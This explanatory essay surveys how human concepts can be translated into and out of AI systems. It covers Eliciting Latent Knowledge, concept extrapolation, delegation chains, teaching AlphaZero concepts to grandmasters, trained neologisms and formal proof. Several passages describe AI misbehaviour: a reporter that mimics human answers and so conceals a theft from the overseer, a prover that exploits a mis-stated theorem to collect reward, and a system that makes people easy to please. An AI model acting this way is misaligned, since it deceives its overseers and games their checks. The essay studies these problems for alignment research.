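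Donald Davidson attacked this idea in a 1974 essay. He argued that to recognise that a creature is speaking, we have to interpret some of what it says, because otherwise we would have no grounds for calling its noises a language. We can interpret it only by assuming that most of its beliefs are true by our own standards. Once we can interpret most of what it says, we can attribute the remaining differences either to its concepts or to its opinions. Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail past and admires the handsome "yawl", which is a similar boat with its smaller mast set farther back. He may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use "yawl" for what others call a ketch. On this view, Copernicus's critics may have meant the planet and been wrong about it.

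Davidson gives reason to doubt that a machine could have a whole system of concepts that no one could ever interpret. Step 3 makes the much weaker claim that the system draws some distinctions its overseers do not currently draw. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives the example of a present-day physicist who arrives in AD 500 with electronic devices. She would have great trouble explaining how they work, but her audience could in principle learn. The essay also discusses concepts that people invent for a purpose, such as "pawn", which nobody would need before deciding to play chess, and predicts that advanced systems will invent many more. People could perhaps acquire such a concept by learning what it is for, so it could be translatable even if no one has translated it yet.

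Davidson also accepted that several interpretations of a speaker can be equally good, and compared them to measuring temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The comparison fits interpretations that differ only in how they describe the same facts, since changing the scale doesn't change whether water is boiling. It doesn't fit the extensions in step 4, because choosing a different extension of "harm" can change the decision about whether to carry out a plan.

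The difficulty of matching concepts also depends on whether people or the machine have the richer model. Many introductions to AI safety use the example of a machine that is told to make people happy and puts electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains. Its goal is a crude version of what people meant, and they see the mistake at once. Here someone has to translate a human concept into a poorer model, and progress in AI may well make this easier by making the machine's goals more detailed. When the machine has the richer model, the human concept is the cruder one.

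Rats can help illustrate this second task. They recognise familiar objects, so something in a rat's brain plays the part of "familiar". We could try to apply this concept on the rat's behalf to a photograph of a familiar object, an exact replica, or a legal document that describes it. The rat's behaviour might support an answer for the replica, but it is hard to see what could make any answer right for the document. A much more capable system may face the same problem with some of our concepts. KataGo shows that both tasks can arise with one system, since it plays better than any human but lacks the beginner's idea of a ring.

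Translation also requires the machine's state to have a definite meaning. In a 2021 book, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever discuss a program that rates loan applicants. They argue that the content of its outputs depends largely on factors outside the program, such as its history and its relations to the world, much as Kripke and Putnam held for human words. Philosophers developed those theories from human examples, so Cappelen and Dever propose removing whatever applies only to people before applying the theories to AI. If they succeed, a machine's state could have a precise meaning that its builders do not know. But this would not affect step 5, because it would not supply the meaning that the human word lacks.

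### Extending a concept from finite data

One argument tries to draw a puzzle from the very success of a translator. Suppose engineers had a method with two guarantees. Given questions that people can answer reliably in a set of cases *E*₀, it produces a reporter that never answers "yes" wrongly, and that correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside *E*₀. The engineers could add the new cases to their data and run the method again. If *B*<sub>k+1</sub> is the set of cases in which the next reporter answers "yes", then

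$$E_{k+1}=E_k\cup B_{k+1}.$$

Every "yes" is correct, so the enlarged set is as trustworthy as the old one. If the method can always be applied again, the process can stop only when no cases remain. The engineers would then have learned from a small set of plain factual answers how to extend a concept to situations no one has imagined.

Extending a concept to new cases often requires knowing what people want it for. Suppose a surgical robot's plan would turn a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's organs would all work, but it would starve because its reversed enzymes could not digest ordinary food. Mirroring a diamond would make no difference to its owner, and moving or rotating either the dog or the diamond would be harmless. A system that correctly stops applying "healthy" to the mirrored dog, but still applies "diamond" to the mirrored diamond, already has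 some information about what people value in each, even though this was not explicit in the answers it learned from.

The puzzle has several weak points. The process may never finish. If the question is whether a Hungarian essay is about astrology, each new reporter might merely learn to ignore one more blank space at the end of the text, so that every round solves a new case without ever solving a difficult essay. Guarantees that fall short of certainty also weaken as labels accumulate. If each new label has one chance in a thousand of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that a thousand labels are all correct is about 37 per cent. Repetition also creates no information, so if the process did reach the right answers, the first set of data and the method's own assumptions must already have implied them.

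A more basic objection is that the argument starts from questions that have an objective answer in every case under consideration. If nothing settles whether "healthy" applies to a mirror-image dog, that case does not belong in the set, and a guarantee about the set does not cover it. So the argument does not establish indeterminacy. The dog looks more like a case of underdetermination, since most owners would say it was not healthy once they learned that it could not eat.

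Finite data also impose a simpler limit. Suppose two communities give the same answers in every judged case but differ about a case that hasn't been judged. A method that receives only those answers will be wrong about one community in that case unless it declines to answer. Programs that learn to tell cats from dogs face the same limit, but they usually work because the alternative concepts that would mislead them are contrived. The limit becomes a practical problem when the alternatives are as natural as "red thing" and "cube".

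### Noise, or a plan nobody understands

Christiano and colleagues avoid most of these problems by asking only questions that already mean something to people, in cases where someone who understood the situation would find the answer unambiguous. They call this narrow elicitation. They also suggest ways to handle some borderline cases, usually by asking why something looks the way it does.

Suppose an AI system models the world as constantly changing fields, and an overseer asks whether a chair is the one she sat on a minute ago. The system should say yes, even though its model contains no lasting chairs. If someone replaced the chair piece by piece during that minute, it may be unclear whether it is the same chair, but it would be plainly false to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

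Similarly, if the system builds a strawberry from scratch, there may be no definite answer to which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry. An overseer can still ask whether the object came from a strawberry plant, whether that plant grew from the seed of another, and so on back to a plant that existed before the system did anything unusual.

In the remaining example, which is closer to those of the ancestors and the ghosts, an AI system knows that viruses cause flu, while its overseers blame miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party in the usual way, Christiano and colleagues would like the system to say that miasma was present, because the pattern that people explain by miasma has a real cause. If a terrorist obtained the guest list and poisoned all ten, it should say that miasma was not the cause. They add that they would never count a wrong answer here as a serious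 failure, because the human idea of miasma is too poor to support unambiguous statements.

When the question "Is this a strawberry?" may be indeterminate, asking about the object's causal history is a sensible alternative, because questions about history usually have determinate answers. The drawback is that the true explanation may involve something the overseer has no concept for. Christiano and colleagues accept that the honest answer may then be that something happened by chance, or for reasons beyond her understanding. They acknowledge that narrow questions cannot distinguish environmental noise from a clever plan that works in a way people do not understand.

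Suppose Alice asks Bob for a number between 1 and 10, and he says "7". Even if tiny machines in his brain had produced that answer by nudging a neuron, Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the explanation, since people expect no other. But if she asks for the capital of France and a machine in his hollowed-out brain produces "Paris", it would be false to say he answered from what he learned at school. People have an ordinary explanation for that answer, so a narrow question can reveal that the explanation is wrong.

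A clever attacker would use events of the first kind. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement, chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world. Five years later, someone who watched it decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes her time to making them. She can ask about every stage of her reasoning and find nothing wrong, and a perfectly honest reporter could answer all her questions without ever warning her.

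She could ask more broadly whether anything influenced her that she would not approve of. Christiano and colleagues doubt that the methods they studied could answer this, and prefer to look for another defence. The broader question also raises the difficulty with step 5 again. People have learned to tell manipulation from persuasion by judging flattery, threats, lies and good arguments. An influence that works through a mechanism no one understands is none of these. Whether she would approve of it once she understood it may depend on how someone explained it to her.

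## Extending human concepts to cases people cannot yet judge

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines concept extrapolation as the ability to take a concept, feature or goal from a narrow training context and extend it safely to a more general one. The idea is that a system can avoid harming whales without knowing whether a whale is a fish. If it can tell that people's answers leave the question open, it can choose a plan that is acceptable either way, or it can ask. Armstrong, a co-author, developed concept extrapolation as a remedy for model splintering.

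### Caution where extensions disagree

The system first lists the extensions of a concept that fit every case people have judged. It then compares what these extensions imply about each plan, avoids plans that do badly under any of them, and asks people about the disagreements that matter.

Suppose the system that looks after the harbour has kept two possible meanings of "fish". One is an animal with a backbone and gills, and the other is an animal with a backbone that always lives in water. The system counts the fish that each plan would save.

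| Plan | Fish saved, if fish need gills | Fish saved, if fish need only live in water |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Stop poachers from taking 100 herring | 100 | 100 |
| Kill 60 dolphins that would have eaten 130 herring | 130 | 70 |

If *F* is the set of readings and *u*(*a*) is the value of plan *a* on reading *u*, a cautious system chooses

$$\max_a\ \min_{u\in F}\ u(a),$$

which is the plan with the best worst case. Here it stops the poachers. If it asks first and the overseer says that fish need gills, it can save another 30 herring. If she says that living in water is enough, it keeps to its plan. When both answers are equally likely, asking is worth 15 herring on average.

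Neither reading allows for the possibility that the overseer objects to killing dolphins whether or not they are fish. De Font-Reaulx points out that a person's values would be fairly easy to predict if they followed a simple principle, such as valuing everything in proportion to pleasure and pain. Most human values seem messier and depend heavily on context, so a short list of readings will often leave out something that people care about.

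The same rule could protect the diamond in the vault. The system would approve a plan only if every reporter that fits the overseer's answers gives "yes" when asked whether the diamond is still there. If a thief hides the theft from the camera, the human simulator answers "yes" and the direct translator answers "no", so the system rejects the plan. Nobody has to know which reporter is the direct translator, but there must be one. If training produces only human simulators, they will all answer "yes" after the same theft, however many there are.

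A list of extensions can also be too long. Almost any new plan leads to a disaster under some contrived extension, so a system that took every extension seriously would never act. Engineers have to remove the contrived ones, and the standard they use determines much of what the system does.

Asking the overseer questions can quickly shorten the list of possible extensions. If each answer eliminates half of those remaining, twenty answers are enough to choose among about a million. This works when the overseer can judge a case once someone explains it. But she can't tell whether an undetectable theft took place, and if her concept doesn't settle a case, her answer creates a new rule. A system that chooses how to word the question could influence which rule she adopts.

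In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), Armstrong and colleagues tested a concept extrapolation algorithm on a simple video game. In the training levels, the coin is always at the right end, so an agent can succeed either by fetching the coin or by running to the right. In the test levels, the coin is somewhere else. They reported that their agent could handle this change without any new information about rewards. The result is useful, but the goal had only two obvious readings, and the experimenters knew which one they wanted. A concept such as "harm" has many more readings, and an AI's overseers may not know which one they want.

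### Delegating to later judges

Some questions are too hard for people to answer today, even with a patient explanation. For example, deciding whether an alien form of life matters morally may require ideas that nobody has yet. In an appendix to "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", Christiano and colleagues suggest that a person could leave such questions to someone better able to answer them. The person would judge only what happens over the next day and choose whom to trust with later decisions.

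An AI system considers many possible worlds, each the result of a different action. In one, it locks a person's door tonight, and in another it leaves the door open. Both worlds contain a version of her tomorrow, and she can ask the system what happened to each version. If one missed a meal and the other did not, she will probably prefer to delegate to the one who ate. She could also delegate to someone wiser than herself, or to someone else entirely if she is about to die.

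Call her choice *H*₁. Since *H*₁ lives in the future, the system has to predict whom *H*₁ would choose in turn, and so on down a long chain:

$$H_0\to H_1\to H_2\to\cdots\to H_{\text{limit}}.$$

The system then takes the action it predicts the last person in the chain would rate highest. Each choice depends on narrow questions about things like food, injury and identity, which a direct translator could answer. By the end of the chain, people may have learned enough to judge matters that *H*₀ could not understand.

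The system would not need to predict their conclusions in detail. Whatever people in the distant future come to want, they will probably be unhappy if they have lost the power to bring it about. The system can therefore keep people safe, acquire resources and influence on their behalf, and wait for instructions.

Christiano and colleagues state four assumptions. The first is that it is relatively easy to keep people safe and fairly happy while the system pursues influence for them. The second is that people accept a future in which AI systems provide the basics and mostly wait for them to work out what is good. The third is that the system can do basic reasoning about what people want and will say, and the fourth is that the people in the chain are basically reasonable. The first assumption looks the most fragile, because rival systems that do not protect anyone may gain influence faster.

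Small risks of error can also accumulate. Suppose each daily choice has one chance in 10,000 of sending the chain into a bad state it never recovers from. Over 30 years, or about 11,000 choices, the chance of avoiding this is about one in three. If the risk is one in a million per choice, the chance of avoiding it is about 99 per cent. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge the danger but consider it unavoidable, since people's choices already shape who they become, with no guarantee that they will end up wiser.

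The comparison with ordinary life leaves out the effect of the search. Most people become whoever their experiences make them, but this system compares a huge number of possible successors and picks the one who looks best. If one successor in 10,000 looks excellent only because of a hidden flaw, a person would rarely become that successor by chance, but a search through a million candidates would find about a hundred such successors.

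Delegation also changes the question when the original concept is indeterminate. Two chains could start with equally good days and end with people who disagree about what counts as harm. If nothing in today's concept favours either answer, the system gets a decision from whichever chain it follows, made by people *H*₀ had some reason to trust. That decision may be good enough for choosing a policy, but it does not translate her original concept.

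### Manipulation that nobody notices

An advertisement that leads a woman to devote her life to paperclips is a problem for delegation because each day in her chain of delegation looks fine, and her later self sincerely approves of the paperclips. Christiano and colleagues tentatively defend delegation by assuming that such influences are rare unless someone carefully selects them.

Before she watches anything, she has no strong preference among the advertisements she might see. Suppose there are 1,000, and only one would make her love paperclips. If the system averages the views of all 1,000 possible later selves, 999 of them will consider a world full of paperclips a poor outcome. The system can reject the plan without knowing how the advertisement works, or even that it is manipulative.

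Averaging can also reject sound judgement that depends on unusual conditions. Christiano and colleagues imagine that people slowly go mad unless they breathe air close to the normal mixture. If only 10 of 1,000 possible mixtures keep a person sane, most of that person's possible later selves will be mad, and the average will favour their opinions. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give extra weight to conditions like those to which people are adapted. This helps with air, but a good argument can be as rare as a manipulative advertisement. If one book in a thousand would persuade someone to give up a cruel practice, averaging would discount that change of mind as an anomaly.

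It might be easier for the system to make future people easy to please than to serve them well. To remove this incentive, Christiano and colleagues propose having people in one possible future evaluate a different one. The system then could not raise a future's score by making its inhabitants content, but the outside evaluators might not share those inhabitants' preferences.

These defences require answers about worlds that never occur, including ones in which an adversary acted differently. Christiano and colleagues think getting such answers may remain an open problem even if someone learns how to train an honest reporter. They present the whole proposal as a rough illustration, and nobody has tested it.

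### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts

Researchers can try to teach people the machine's concepts instead of waiting for people's own concepts to develop. In *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Kim (2023) pictured human and machine concepts as two overlapping circles, *H* and *M*. The part of *M* outside *H* contains concepts that only machines have. Kim's example is the 37th move by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and they still cannot easily generalise it.

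Kim expects unwelcome surprises to come from the same region, so people need to extend *H* to protect themselves as well as to gain new knowledge. She compares the task to explaining *jeong*, a Korean word for a non-romantic affection that grows slowly. An outsider can understand it, but only after learning a good deal about Korean culture.

Chess is a convenient place to try this because it has agreed experts and a clear measure of strength. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, compared its representations with human chess concepts and found that they nevertheless had much in common. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the concepts AlphaZero did not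 share with human players and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these were likely to involve something the program had learned near the end of its training. When AlphaZero looks ahead from a position, it finds one preferred sequence of moves and many inferior ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept accounts for the preference and corresponds to a direction *v* in the network's activations. They searched for it by solving

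$$\min_v \|v\|_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z^{+}_{t}\ \ge\ v\cdot z^{-}_{t,j}\quad\text{for all } t\le T,\ j\le\tilde T.$$

Here *z*⁺ contains the network's activations at step *t* of the preferred sequence, and *z*⁻ contains those for an inferior sequence that branches off at step *j*. *T* is the length of the preferred sequence, and the last branch comes at step *T̃*. The formula minimises the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries, which favours directions that use few of the network's units. As written, it allows a direction made up entirely of zeros, so a working version has to require some positive difference between the sequences. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

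The researchers tested whether each of the resulting directions represented a concept that could be taught. As the student, they used an earlier copy of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions that illustrate the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. They counted a concept as teachable if the student learned faster from its positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

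They also tested whether each remaining direction was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human ones, and discarded another 27.1 per cent. About 1.7 per cent of the original directions passed both filters. This test for novelty is indirect because it uses AlphaZero's activations for both sets of games. It can identify patterns that are rare in human play, but a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely appears in games.

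Each player first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. The players then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, with no labels or explanations, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
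| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The changes in the table are calculated from the numbers of puzzles solved. But the paper lists +6 for the fourth player, which doesn't match its counts.

One of the concepts involves accepting an apparent loss for a lasting advantage. In a puzzle that illustrates it, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero would first send the bishop further, to provoke a black pawn into advancing, and then bring it back to that square. The pawn's advance weakens the black king's defences. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen, which players value at nine points, for a bishop and a knight, together worth six, and still have the better game. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice loses. The player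 who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before being taught and two of four afterwards.

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. If each of the ten changes were equally likely to be a rise or a fall, eight or more would be rises about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls in whole puzzles imply one of at least 0.3. The result is encouraging, but four players and about a hundred puzzles cannot support much more than a proof of concept, which is how the researchers describe it.

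The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, although it made such a comparison for the student network. Some of the gain may therefore come from easier puzzles in the second round, or from a general readiness to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise both possibilities, though they think players this experienced are hard to prime in that way.

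An earlier version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes a grandmaster's failure with one concept, giving up material to gain space on the board. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle for this concept before being taught it, but rejected AlphaZero's move in another afterwards. In the final round, players also often mentioned the right move in their written comments but then chose a different one, perhaps because familiar strategies still seemed safer.

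Even a player who solves more puzzles may have learned a different concept from AlphaZero's. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear what the positions for the bishop-and-queen concept have in common. A few correct moves are consistent with several concepts, just as eight judgements about animals are consistent with several meanings of "fish". This matters less in chess, because further play can show whether the player's version works. An overseer who learned a machine's concept of a safe plan could not test her version this way on plans whose results she could not judge.

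### New words and conversations

Chess players could learn from examples because they already knew the game extremely well. For AI systems in general, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing words. A new word could stand for a human concept that people want a machine to learn, or for a machine concept that people want to understand. People could in principle describe most of these concepts in existing words, but that would be as awkward as describing a house every time they wanted to mention one. A new word also discourages people from assuming that a machine's concept of "sentiment", for example, is the same as theirs.

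Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the vector for that word. The training prompts contain the word, and each is paired with one response that fits the intended meaning and one that does not. In one demonstration, the researchers taught a version of Google's open model Gemma a word for variety, then had it guess a hidden number from 1 to 9. Without the word, the model nearly always guesses 5 or 7, so it has only about a 20 per cent chance of finding the number even after 100 guesses, whereas random guessing has a 69 per cent chance after ten. With the word in the prompt, the model's guesses became far more varied and its chances rose sharply.

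Another word was meant to convey one of the model's concepts to people. The researchers had Gemma rate its own responses and trained the word on pairs of high-rated and low-rated ones. When they asked for an "extremely good" tiramisu recipe, with the new word in place of "good", the answer was effusive. When they asked for an "extremely not good" one, the model refused to give a recipe. On average, Gemma rated the first kind of response 3.8 out of 5 and the second 3.2. This shows that Gemma tends to rate refusals poorly, which is useful to know but not a concept unfamiliar to people.

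A model can also describe the meaning it has learned for a new word. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven styles of answer and asked Gemma to explain them or list synonyms. They then replaced each new word in the prompt with Gemma's explanation and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. In the table, 0 per cent is the model's ordinary behaviour and 100 per cent matches the examples used to train the word.

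| Style of answer | New word | Model's explanation | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The words worked well for everything except long answers. On average, the explanations worked nearly as well as the words, but the model was much better at producing the style with frequent use of "like" than at explaining it.

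Such explanations can mislead people who rely on them, because a model may understand a word differently than people do. For the word that meant single-sentence answers, Gemma suggested the synonym "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Both models therefore treat "lack" as a request for brevity, which English speakers would not expect. Replacing a new word with its explanation tests whether the two mean the same thing to the model, but not whether a person would understand the explanation that way.

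Conversation can repair some of these mismatches. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) gives the example of a request to make a poster more appealing to a five-year-old. The system adds cartoons and bright colours, but the user wanted bold shapes and less text. If she says only that the result is too childish, the system may change the wrong thing. In the paper's framework, the system lists the features it is treating as relevant, the target for each and their order of importance. The user can then add "amount of text" to the list, put readability first, or compare the poster to a museum display instead of a birthday invitation.

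The framework is based on a synthesis of earlier research and worked examples, and it does not assume that the system's stated interpretation reveals its internal state. It suits cases like the poster, where the person recognises what she wanted when she sees it. *Constituting What Counts* proposes a more fixed role for people, who decide which lasting things a scene contains while the machine infers the processes those things take part in. An overseer could then insist that a model of the sea include individual fish. But a machine that predicts the sea from flows of energy would still have to find the fish in its own variables, which requires the translation the overseer was looking for.

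### Checking a proof without sharing its concepts

People can sometimes trust a result without learning the ideas behind it. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented the factors of a number that earlier mathematicians knew to be composite but could not factorise:

$$2^{67}-1=193{,}707{,}721\times 761{,}838{,}257{,}287.$$

Finding these factors took him years, but anyone can check them by multiplication, whatever method he used.

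Formal proof extends this advantage to general theorems. In a language such as Lean, a mathematician writes the statement and every step of the proof precisely enough for a small program, called the kernel, to check that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. An AI system can introduce any concept in its proof, however strange, but each is an abbreviation for something the system has defined in more basic terms, so an unfamiliar concept cannot make an invalid step pass the check.

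The final statement is different, because people have to confirm that it says what they meant. Take the conjecture that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. For natural numbers *n* and *p*, a correct formal version is

$$\forall n\,\exists p\;\big(p>n\ \wedge\ p\text{ is prime}\ \wedge\ p+2\text{ is prime}\big).$$

It says that beyond every number *n* there is another pair. Now suppose someone writes "if" where "and" belongs:

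$$\forall n\,\exists p\;\big(p>n\ \rightarrow\ (p\text{ is prime}\ \wedge\ p+2\text{ is prime})\big).$$

A system can prove this in one line by choosing *p* = 0. Since 0 is never greater than *n*, the condition is false and the whole statement is true. The kernel would rightly accept the proof, although it proves nothing about twin primes. A system rewarded for proving theorems has an incentive to exploit such an error, or to introduce one if it writes the statements itself.

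Checking the statement is usually much less work than following the proof. Mathematicians can test a formal definition of "prime" on cases they have already judged, such as 7 and 9. They can also prove that two definitions agree in every case, which an overseer cannot do for "fish". For example, "has exactly two divisors" and "is greater than 1 and not the product of two smaller numbers" pick out the same natural numbers, including those nobody will ever examine.

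If an AI system writes a mathematics paper and supplies a Lean proof of the main theorem, a reader can concentrate on checking whether the formal theorem matches the claim in the text. Without a formal proof, somebody has to follow the argument, which may take a long time if it uses unfamiliar concepts. A complete Lean proof shows that the theorem is true but does not explain why, so mathematicians who want to use the proof's ideas elsewhere still have to learn them.

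Outside mathematics, the hard part of a proof is usually stating what to prove. An engineer could prove that the vault's software never opens the door without the right code. But the proof would cover only her formal description of the software and the door, so it would still hold if a thief cut through the wall. She would need a description of everything that could happen to the diamond, including methods of theft that nobody has thought of, to prove that it is safe. Proving that a plan harms no one would first require her to define "harm" for every case the plan might produce.
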